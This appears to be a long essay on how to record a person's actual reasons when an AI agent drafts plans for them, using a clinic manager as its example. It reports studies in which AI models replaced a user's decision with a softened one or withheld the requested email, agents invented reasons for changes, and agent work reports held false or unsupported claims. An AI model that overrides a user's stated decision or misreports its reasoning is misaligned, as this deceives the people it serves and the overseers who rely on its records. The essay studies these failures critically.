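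It also happens with opinions that people ought to care about more. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just given. People missed about a third of the reversals even when they had chosen an end of the scale.

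In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written text. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers and picked the better one from each pair. In four of the 20 trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice. In 91% of the 200 swaps, they didn't object. One person chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star", then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

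But people who say nothing may still have noticed the swap. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of 64 people across two similar experiments. Participants' pupils widened when the computer displayed the wrong picture, whether or not they mentioned it, and some people later identified swaps they hadn't reported at the time. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often detect the change but hesitate to report it.

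If that is right, people know their own minds better than the original experiments suggested. This matters less for the clinic's record, because a false reason stays in the file whether the manager missed it or noticed it and kept quiet. But it does affect the remedy, because a prominent button marked "that wasn't my reason" would help only a manager who had noticed the mistake.

The clinic also differs from these experiments in two ways that have opposite effects. The participants had made a choice, whereas the manager never made one about overbooking, so she has less to notice. But the clinic is her own, and Hall and colleagues found that politically active people were better at catching reversals on current issues than on abstract principles. She would very likely object to a record that said she had dropped the phone calls to save money.

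### How easily people go along with an AI

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer as one's own without examining it. The paper distinguishes this from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over a particular task but keeps thinking, like an accountant with a calculator. The manager would have been offloading if she had asked the agent for five ways to reduce missed appointments and picked one for reasons of her own.

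Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

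| First experiment, 359 people | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 46% |
| Chatbot available, giving right answers | 71% |
| Chatbot available, giving wrong answers | 32% |

People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its advice about 80% of the time. Access to it also raised people's confidence by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, although roughly half of its answers were wrong. In a later experiment, when people got immediate feedback and a small payment for each correct answer, the share of wrong advice they rejected rose from 20% to 42%. The clinic could hardly reproduce those conditions, since the manager won't learn within seconds whether overbooking was a mistake.

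These results don't measure how often people approve plans they don't want, because a puzzle has a correct answer, while the right plan for the manager depends on what she wants. The rise in confidence may matter more for the record, because a manager who feels sure about a plan will probably tell an investigator that she thought it through. Shaw and Nave suggest that people may even come to believe the AI's reasoning was their own, but they measured answers and confidence, not where people thought their reasoning came from.

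In *When History Overrides Intent*, Wei Yang (2026) tested something much closer to approving a plan. In a role-played investment, 360 people worked with a scripted assistant on a letter promoting a startup. Then a leading investor pulled out. All 360 chose to withdraw their own money and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. The full text was on the screen, but nothing marked the change.

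Of these 60 people, 45 approved and sent the altered letter, seven sent a letter that did cancel the investment, and eight sent nothing. In Yang's survey afterward, 34 of the 45 said they wanted suspension and 11 said they wanted cancellation. For those 11, a record of what they approved would contradict what they said they wanted.

Many of the other 34 may have been wavering already, so the letter did not necessarily give them a new intention. In a comparison group of 60 who received the letter they had asked for, 26 also said afterwards that they would rather suspend the investment. Counting everyone in each group, 70% favored suspension after the altered letter and 43% after the correct one. The single unmarked alteration therefore seems to have changed the minds of about a quarter of the group that received it.

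The participants had no real money at stake and couldn't edit the letter directly. They also stated their final intent only after sending it, so nobody knows what they understood when they clicked. But the altered letter was realistic. In a separate test, Yang had six real AI models talk a founder through taking a company public. The founder decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses, only nine carried out that decision, while 45 withheld the email and 36 turned the decision into a pause or a delay.

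An agent's plan is usually longer than a letter, and it may mention an important choice in half a line, as with single-blind review in the conference software. People may well read such plans less closely than Yang's participants read their letters. But they may read more closely when their own patients or customers will bear the consequences.

### Three kinds of debt

When a manager goes along with a plan, problems don't appear until somebody has to change or explain it. Storey calls such delayed problems in software "debts" and separates three kinds by where the problem lies.

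| Debt | What is wrong | Where | A version for the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Hurried or messy work that is hard to change | The code | Somebody has to change the reminder time in four separate places |
| Cognitive | The team no longer shares an understanding of the system | People's heads | Nobody can say what happens on a day when every patient comes |
| Intent | Goals, limits and reasons are missing or out of date | Documents | No file says that the calls stopped for lack of staff |

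The student team blamed the first kind for getting stuck in week eight, but Storey concluded that the other two were the cause. The students had no record of their reasons and couldn't explain how the parts of their software were supposed to work together. These problems make each other worse, because newcomers can't learn reasons that nobody recorded, and people who don't understand a system can't record the reasons behind it. This is one teacher's account of one team, and Storey allows that the code may have been messy as well.

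An AI-written record takes no effort from the manager, but it doesn't reduce the intent debt if the agent invented her reason for overbooking. The clinic still doesn't know what she wants, and now has a document that appears to explain it. Storey also warns that generated explanations can make cognitive debt harder to detect, since a team with many of them appears to understand its own system.

Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues reported in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (October 2026) what working programmers write about this problem. They searched Google and several publishing platforms, followed up references and used an AI model to find 135 candidates, mostly blog posts and company articles. They discarded the irrelevant ones, scored the rest on criteria such as the author's expertise and the evidence offered, and kept 76.

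The programmers say that when code works and passes its tests, nobody notices the missing understanding until something breaks or has to change. One says that a ten-minute fix can then turn into a four-hour investigation. Another says of the lost reasons that "the codebase persists. The justification does not". They suggest remedies such as smaller changes, written reasons and "comprehension gates". In one such gate, an agent quizzes developers about new code and blocks the code until they can explain it.

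This is good evidence of what programmers who write about AI worry about, but not of how common the problem is, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no counts. The sources were also not independent of Storey, who co-wrote the study. Publication peaked in March 2026, the month after her blog post made the term popular, though the researchers excluded articles that merely restated her position. They did not test any of the remedies, so we don't know whether a team that has to pass a quiz can change its code more safely a year later.

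### What is lost when the AI does the writing

People sometimes discover that their reasons are bad when they write them down. In *Commit Description as a Thinking Tool*, the programmer Krishnan (2026) recalls that, before AI agents, describing each major code change took five to ten minutes. Explaining a change meant rereading it, which sometimes led to a different or better one.

Agents can now write these descriptions, but Krishnan objects that they make up a reason for a change when they don't know the real one. Krishnan also argues that even when an agent knows the reason and writes a convincing description, the programmer still has to check whether the code matches it. So Krishnan lets agents write code but writes the descriptions by hand, believing that a programmer who can't explain a change doesn't understand it.

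Krishnan also mentions sentences that begin "I am doing this until we…", which an agent often can't complete because the condition seemed too obvious for anyone to write down. The manager's decision about phone calls is an example. If she had to finish "No phone calls until…", she would probably write "we hire a receptionist", and her successor would know when to reconsider the decision.

*Why I still hand write my commit messages* (2026) also says that writing helps with thinking a change through, but its author sometimes lacks the mental energy for it. They don't require it of anyone else, even on projects they run, because experience has taught them that it isn't worth trying. Both of these people enjoy writing commit messages, and the research on older notations found mixed evidence that recording reasons improves a design, so I would be surprised if most managers took to it.

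Writing also doesn't guarantee reflection. Wu's participants had to type a justification for each swapped answer, but doing so rarely made them object. By then, they had finished choosing and could see only the wrong answer. Krishnan, by contrast, writes with the code at hand and can still change it. If the manager had to type a reason only after approving the plan, she would be in much the same position as Wu's participants and would probably write something plausible.

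### Haven't managers always approved other people's plans?

It is normal for a hospital director to sign a staff schedule that a deputy drafted, even if the director has no view on some of the shifts. Storey reports a similar objection to her own argument, that people may not need to understand the details, just as managers have always had to trust their teams.

The objection is largely right about what approval requires. The manager can reasonably want fewer missed appointments and leave the method to someone competent. That is a real intent, and an accurate record of it could read, "The manager approved the plan as a whole. The agent chose the overbooking rate."

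But the comparison is weaker when somebody later asks about the plan. If the question next spring is why the clinic overbooks by 5%, a human deputy who had drafted the same plan could answer that the figure came from a web page. The deputy might misremember, but would at least be the person whose reason it was. An agent asked the same question may give a reason it never acted on. Tavantzis and colleagues quote a programmer who points out that a departing engineer still has memories and leaves notes and messages behind, whereas the knowledge in an AI session disappears when the session ends. A saved transcript would preserve some of it.

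The deputy also works at the clinic. They have met patients without mobile phones at the front desk, and they have a reason to be careful about overbooking because they will have to face the crowded waiting room. The manager trusts the deputy partly for these reasons, which don't apply to the agent. Agents can also draft many more plans than a deputy could, but the manager has no more time to read them.

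Approval among people doesn't always leave a clear record either, as investigators found at General Motors. The old practice therefore gives a manager a good excuse for having no view on overbooking. But it is a poor model for keeping records, and it doesn't justify recording that she had a view.

### Asking the manager what she wants

If the clinic wants to record the manager's intent, someone or something has to ask her for it, and the timing matters a good deal.

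The agent could ask the manager for her goals and limits before it shows her a plan, so that she can't take her reasons from the plan. Wu similarly suggests that people who rate AI answers state their criteria before they commit to a choice, and some of the programmers in the study by Tavantzis and colleagues recommend forming an expectation before consulting an AI. If the agent asked what the plan must avoid, the manager might well say that nobody is free to make calls. If it asked who might lose out, she might remember the patients without mobile phones while the agent can still plan for them. But she would not mention overbooking, because it hasn't occurred to her.

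Stating a goal first is also not enough by itself. All of Yang's participants had signed a statement about withdrawing their money and asked for a cancellation letter, yet three-quarters of that one group then sent a suspension letter. Somebody has to compare the plan with the goal. Software could do this for the clinic and tell the manager that overbooking doesn't serve any aim she mentioned.

Another method is to ask about one rejected option before she approves the plan. The agent might write, "This plan has no phone calls. What would make you want them?" In a few seconds, her answer would give the reason and the condition under which it would stop applying. The question should not suggest a reason, because she may agree with it out of politeness or haste. If the agent always asks about the option it considered longest, it may ask about phone calls every time and never about overbooking.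 It would do better to ask about whatever it added without her prompting.

She should also be able to answer "no view". In the survey by Hall and colleagues, the trick had no effect on people who had chosen the neutral midpoint, but only because reversing a midpoint answer on the scale leaves it unchanged. Similarly, if the record shows that the manager had no view on overbooking, nobody can later quote it as evidence that she wanted to keep the doctors busy.

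| Question | Probable result at the clinic | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and limits, before she sees the plan | Fewer missed appointments; nobody free to make calls; perhaps the patients without mobile phones | Overbooking, and anything else she hasn't thought of |
| One rejected option, before she approves | "No calls until we hire a receptionist" | Every choice the agent doesn't ask about |
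| Each item, with "no view" allowed | No view on overbooking or on the 48 hours | Views she would have formed if she had stopped to think |

The manager might choose "no view" for everything to finish sooner. That would be disappointing but accurate, and anyone overseeing the clinic would learn that nobody had examined the plan. It would probably be worse if she avoided "no view" when it was true. Architects often left weaknesses out of their records, and a manager may feel that "no view" makes her look negligent. Tavantzis and colleagues advise organizations not to judge individual developers by how well they understand AI-written code, because people would then hide what they don't understand. If the clinic's board treats "no view" as a failing, the manager will type a reason even when she has none.

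None of these experiments compared the three questions on people approving an agent's real plans, so which would work best is partly guesswork. One practical advantage of "no view" over a reason the agent supplies is that it shows the clinic which decision still needs attention. The manager could then ask the doctors about overbooking before the first extra patient arrives.

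## Do the benefits now outweigh the costs?

A clinic manager who wrote down her reasons in 1990 would have been writing mainly for her successor, but today she would also be writing for the AI agent she uses that afternoon. If she asks it to fill next week's empty appointments, it can read in her notes that nobody is free to make phone calls and leave calls out of its plan. The notes take her a minute to write, and she benefits from them herself within hours.

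This would answer much of Grudin's objection that designers do the work and other people benefit. In the earlier example, recording a decision was worth a designer's own time if she was the reader at least a third of the time. A manager whose own agent reads every entry will easily pass that threshold, provided the entries improve the agent's work.

### Do agents work better with a record?

Programmers evidently write more when the reader is their own AI agent. Many software projects keep instructions for agents in a text file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of each session. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census of 22,854 popular GitHub projects, of which 26.3%, or about 6,000, had such instructions. Buchgeher's group found only 921 projects with decision records, more than ten years after Nygard named the format.

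But these files mostly contain directions, such as how to test the program, where its parts are and which conventions to follow. Several researchers have tested whether such directions help.

*Formal Architecture Descriptors as Navigation Primitives for AI Coding Agents* (Jin, 2026) tested an agent on 24 tasks that involved finding the right piece of code, with and without a description of the program's structure. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written an instruction file, and on 300 tasks from a standard test. It compared the developers' files with AI-written ones and with no file. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) measured how much time and text agents needed with and without an instruction file. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared two agents over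 288 runs.

| Test | Tasks completed | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Jin, description of the program | 58–63%, against 54% without | 33–44% fewer steps |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | Up 2.4% on average, which could be chance | Cost up by as much as 19% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, AI-written files | Down 0.5% and 2%, which could be chance | Cost up 20% and 23% |
| *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* | No figure | Median time down 29%; 20% less text on average |
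| Khatri, Claude Code | 56%, against 53% without | Mostly unchanged |
| Khatri, Codex | 57%, against 59% without | Unchanged |

An instruction file therefore seems to do little to improve an agent's chance of success, although Khatri's experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The results on effort conflict, perhaps partly because agents follow the instructions in the files. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Agents with a file also ran more tests, which raises the cost but isn't necessarily wasted effort.

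Khatri looked at tasks that agents had narrowly failed and found that the agents hadn't lacked any fact a file could have supplied. In one task, the agent built the whole feature but introduced a bug. A file did seem to help on a project whose full test suite takes over 20 minutes. When a file warned about this, Claude ran the full suite less often and finished about 24% sooner, though this result comes from only five tasks.

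Jin's results also need some caution. They come from one developer's own projects, and across 7,012 of Jin's real sessions, agents that read the description showed no advantage over agents that didn't. Jin suggests that writing the description may have helped the developer think more clearly, whether or not an agent read it. Supporters of IBIS and QOC made much the same argument.

The description also helped less with a stronger model, which could navigate the code without it. Such directions will probably lose value as agents improve, because an agent can work them out from the code. But the clinic stopped phoning patients because of a staff shortage, and if nobody wrote that in the patient files, an agent can't find it there, however good it becomes.

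None of these experiments compared a rule and its reason with the same rule alone. The closest evidence comes from Dosu, a company that sells shared memory for agents. *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* (Dolezal, 2026) analyzed 107 sessions in which Claude Code and Codex worked on a toolkit for building AI applications. Dosu extracted 242 facts that the agents learned, and 68 of them came up again on a different task.

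The need to build certain parts of the toolkit before testing others came up in 59 sessions across 40 tasks. The project's AGENTS.md already listed the build step, and Codex loaded that file every time. But the setup instructions didn't explain what would go wrong without the step, so an agent that met the resulting error still had to work out what had caused it. This suggests that an explanation can be useful even to a reader who already has the rule. However, Dosu didn't test whether agents would have worked faster with the explanation, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Dosu also found wrong file locations in its own saved pages, and a claim that the cited source didn't support.

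### What happens when the record is wrong

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) counted how often agents chose the better form in ten decisions where a project's written standard could disagree with its code. One decision was whether to store money as a whole number of cents or as a decimal that can pick up rounding errors.

| Written standard | Better form chosen |
|---|---|
| Correct | 100% |
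| None | 33% |
| Out of date | 0% |

The agents did worse with the outdated standard than they would have with none. With it, they chose the worse form every time, even though the existing code used the better one.

Outdated instructions do less damage when the agent runs into an error. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, took three instructions from real projects that became wrong when somebody moved the files they named. In 732 runs, two Claude models tried to fix bugs with the outdated instruction, a corrected one or none, and they succeeded in nearly every run under all three conditions.

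One old instruction gave a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed. The agents used the folder in 78 of 80 runs. The command tested nothing, but the computer reported success because of the way the agents shortened its output. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the first check of the repair was one of these empty tests. Sonnet noticed and recovered, but the old command added about two steps, making it 7.8 instead of 5.8.

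Of the 133 runs that followed an outdated instruction, only 21 ended with a report that mentioned the mismatch, and no agent corrected the file in any of the 732 runs. The next agent will therefore lose the same two steps. The agents had been asked only to fix a bug. But human maintainers let documents go out of date in the same way, and agents can repeat this many times a day.

An outdated reason is harder to notice than a missing folder because it doesn't produce an error. Davidson (2026), in *Coding Agents Love Decision Records*, finds decision records very useful for agents but has seen agents "fight tooth and nail" for obsolete ones. One agent was adding a feature to a program whose decision record still described an old storage design as mandatory. The agent kept the old design and added another layer to make the new feature fit, instead of questioning the record. This is one programmer's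 experience, but an agent at the clinic might make the same mistake and plan around "no phone calls" for years after a receptionist arrives.

Outdated instructions are common enough for this to matter. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Mehtiyev et al., 2026) searched the instruction files of 356 sampled projects for references to code that no longer exists, and found possible examples in 23% of the projects. As with ordinary documentation, this kind of search misses reasons that have stopped being true.

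*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested a one-sentence remedy, which told agents to follow the existing code when a document conflicts with it and to point out each inconsistency. The two agents then reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. If the code was wrong, an agent following this instruction would copy the programmer's mistake, but the programmer would at least be told about the inconsistency.

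### Running the numbers again

In the earlier model, a record had a 41% chance of saving its reader 240 minutes. If it took 10 minutes to write and never misled anyone, it was worth writing when the chance *q* that somebody would need it was above about 10%. If AI cuts the writing time to one minute, the threshold falls to about 1%.

Now suppose that the AI-written record misleads its reader 20% of the time and each mistake wastes 480 minutes, because the reader acts on it and then has to undo the work. The average saving becomes

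0.41 × 240 − 0.20 × 480 = 98.4 − 96 = 2.4 minutes,

and *q* has to be above 1 ÷ 2.4, or about 42%. The record takes a tenth of the time to write but needs four times the chance of use to justify it.

| Minutes to write and check | Chance of misleading the reader | Chance of use needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 20% | 42% |
| ½ | 20% | 21% |
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 6 | 5% | 8% |

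In the 42% case, halving the writing time lowers the threshold to 21%, while halving the errors lowers it to 2%. Accuracy matters more because writing the record now takes little time, while every use of it carries a risk of error. The last row adds five minutes of checking, which makes the record take six times as long to produce but still lowers the threshold from 42% to 8%. If the chance of misleading the reader rises above 20.5%, the record does more harm than good even if it takes no time to produce.

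The 20% and the 480 minutes are invented but not absurd. Yang, He and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of the agents' work reports they checked, though many of those claims would not mislead anyone for a whole day.

Agents may read the same record in every session, so *q* becomes a number of uses rather than a probability and can be far above 1. This multiplies losses as well as savings. If a record misleads its reader 25% of the time, each use loses an average of 21.6 minutes (98.4 − 120 = −21.6). Fifty uses of a record that took a minute to write would waste 18 hours.

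These figures assume that a bad explanation may waste hours of an agent's time, as it may a person's. An agent that can check a claim against the code may lose only a few seconds to a wrong one, as Sonnet did with the missing folder, but a correct one would also have saved it only a few seconds. The large savings and losses come from claims the agent can't check, which include most of a person's reasons for a decision.

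The benefits probably outweigh the costs for a short record of what people actually said, especially where their own agents will read it. I doubt they do for a large collection of reasons that an AI composed and nobody checked.

### Which of the old problems has AI solved?

*The writer's burden* has mostly shifted rather than disappeared. The manager no longer has to write an entry, but she has to answer a question and correct what the agent writes. If agents draft thirty plans a week for her and each needs a minute, that takes half an hour, and she may well start clicking through without reading. She benefits sooner than a designer did in 1990, though.

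AI has nearly removed the problem of *structure*, since a model can sort the notes later. The format also seems to matter little to an AI reader. Jin asked a model 20 questions about the same program in four formats, and it got 95% right in each. Nobody needs to argue, as the designers of the gas jet device did, about whether "handling power failure" is an option or a criterion, unless the argument helps them think.

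AI may make the problem of *tacit knowledge* worse. When the engineer who distrusted a joint left the field on the form blank, a reader could at least see that something was missing. An agent can fill the field with a plausible argument about metal fatigue that may not be her reason. It could help if, instead of guessing, it asked her which other joints had given her the same feeling.

*Fear of blame* is likely to get worse as well. Saved transcripts keep remarks that people would never have put in a report, and AI makes those remarks much easier to find. Valukas's team had to go through more than 41 million documents at General Motors, whereas a model could search such a collection for every sentence in which somebody sounded worried. If better searching tripled the chance that a candid note would lead to questioning by lawyers, the engineer in the earlier example would expect to lose three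 hours instead of one, so she would have more reason to keep quiet. Keeping her notes private would help her, but the next reader couldn't learn from them.

AI could help with *decay*, although it also speeds decay up by changing programs faster than people can update the records. One promising use is finding the other decisions that a change affects. For example, GOV.UK's publishing software has a decision record about saving every revision of a document to a database. That decision depends on an earlier decision to have the database, but the record has no reference to it. If the team reversed the earlier decision, somebody searching for references to it would miss the later one.

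*Premise Recovery in Software Design* (Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer, 2026) examined 60 decision records for dependencies like this. Two AI models labeled the dependencies, and 16 of the 58 on which their labels fully agreed were missing from the text. A simple comparison of words found 44% of the labeled dependencies. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, found 85%, and 68% of its suggestions were correct. The model is accurate enough to produce a list of records to recheck, since a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to read a page.

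Sandulu and colleagues also looked for decisions that teams had kept after replacing the decisions they depended on. They found only two or three among 66 replacements, but they searched thoroughly in only 30 cases. Either the problem is rarer than it sounds or most examples are hard to find.

Models are less suited to checking whether a team still follows a decision. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* found that all the models it tested were much better at confirming that code complied with a record than at detecting violations, which are what matter for catching decay. A reason can also lapse without any change to the code, so an agent would need access to the staff list to detect that the clinic has a new receptionist.

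AI helps most with *retrieval*. Unlike the manager's successor, an agent that loads the record at the start of a session doesn't need to think of searching for "phone calls". But it also reads every irrelevant entry. Gloaguen and colleagues measured higher costs with files that averaged only 641 words in the projects that had them, and they recommend including only instructions that the agent needs and can't find in the project's main documentation. A clinic that saved every decision would soon have a much longer file.

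### Can a rule replace an incentive?

If people won't record their reasons voluntarily, a government could require them to. The European Union's AI Act already sets record-keeping rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 of the Act requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use.

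These rules don't apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. An agent that sends appointment reminders would probably not count as high-risk, so the clinic might not have to keep even a log under these rules.

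If it did keep one, the log might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:14 | Agent proposes a plan |
| 9:16 | Manager approves the plan |
| 9:17 | Agent schedules the first text messages |

The two minutes between the proposal and the approval are a clue to how carefully she read the plan. But the log could satisfy a rule about recording events without mentioning the staff shortage or her lack of a view on overbooking. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, *Article 12* also requires the log to identify the people who verified the result. An investigator would then learn from the log whom to ask, but not their reasons.

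The 2026 regulation does give the EU's AI Office, which enforces part of the Act, the power to ask for reasons. When the Office inspects a company whose system it supervises, it can question staff and record their answers. It can also fine companies that respond to its requests with misleading information. Staff would be explaining decisions after the fact, so a manager might sincerely repeat a reason that her AI agent had written for her. She would be safer with a record from the time of the decision, which gives her some incentive to keep one.

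A law could instead require a written reason for every approval. Inspectors could easily enforce it by checking for empty fields, but people could just as easily comply without thinking. Many of the architects surveyed by Tang and colleagues probably called their records complete because they had filled in every section of a template. An AI makes this kind of compliance almost effortless, since the manager could ask the agent to fill in her reasons and the result would be written well enough to pass inspection.

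Compulsion worked better at Rolls-Royce because engineers had to bring their DRed charts to design reviews, where other people would look at them. The clinic could copy this by requiring the doctors to discuss any part of a plan on which the manager had no view. She would then have a reason to say honestly that she had no view, since that would put the item on the agenda.

### A minimal record for the clinic

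If the agent had asked the manager a few questions before she approved its plan, and its software had combined her answers with the log, the whole record could have fit on half a page.

| Decision | Reason, and who supplied it | Not considered | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patients 48 hours ahead | Agent: texts take almost no staff time. Manager: no view on the timing | Other timings | In three months, using attendance records |
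| No phone calls | Manager: nobody is free to make them | Volunteers | When the clinic hires a receptionist |
| Overbook by 5% | Agent: keeps the doctors busy. Log: a web page the agent opened recommends 5%. Manager: no view | Waiting times; the doctors' opinion | Before it starts, and again if fewer patients miss appointments |
| Patients without a mobile phone: undecided | Manager: they must keep coming | How to remind them | Before the first texts go out |

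The entry on overbooking includes a dependency that wasn't in the plan. Overbooking makes sense only while patients keep missing appointments, which the texts are meant to prevent. If the texts work, the clinic will have five more patients than it has room for.

If the record marks who supplied each reason, the next agent also knows how firmly to hold to it. The manager ruled out phone calls herself, so an agent that wants to bring them back should ask her. She had no view on the 5%, which came from the advertisement, so the agent can propose 3% without treating the old figure as policy. Without these marks, both would look equally binding, and an agent like the one Davidson describes might defend the 5% as stubbornly as that one defended the old storage design.

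Davidson tells agents to follow accepted decisions, but to stop and discuss it when a new task conflicts with one. The clinic could put the same instruction at the top of its record. Davidson also keeps only the current text of each decision in view and leaves earlier versions in version control, because agents asked to update a record tend to explain every change in it. The clinic could store the transcript and the log separately, where an investigator could find them but the agent wouldn't have to read them each morning.

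The manager herself says that nobody is free to make calls, insists that patients without mobile phones keep coming, and chooses "no view" twice, which should take about a minute. The agent fills in the rest, and she can easily check most of it because she can tell at a glance whether the words beside her name are hers.

Nobody has tested this format, and the list of things not considered will always be incomplete. If the agent writes the list, it can include waiting times and volunteers, but not a problem that neither the agent nor the manager has thought of. The review dates are useless unless somebody acts on them. Software can put the three-month check in the manager's calendar, and if the agent can see the staff list, it can ask her about phone calls in the week the new receptionist starts.
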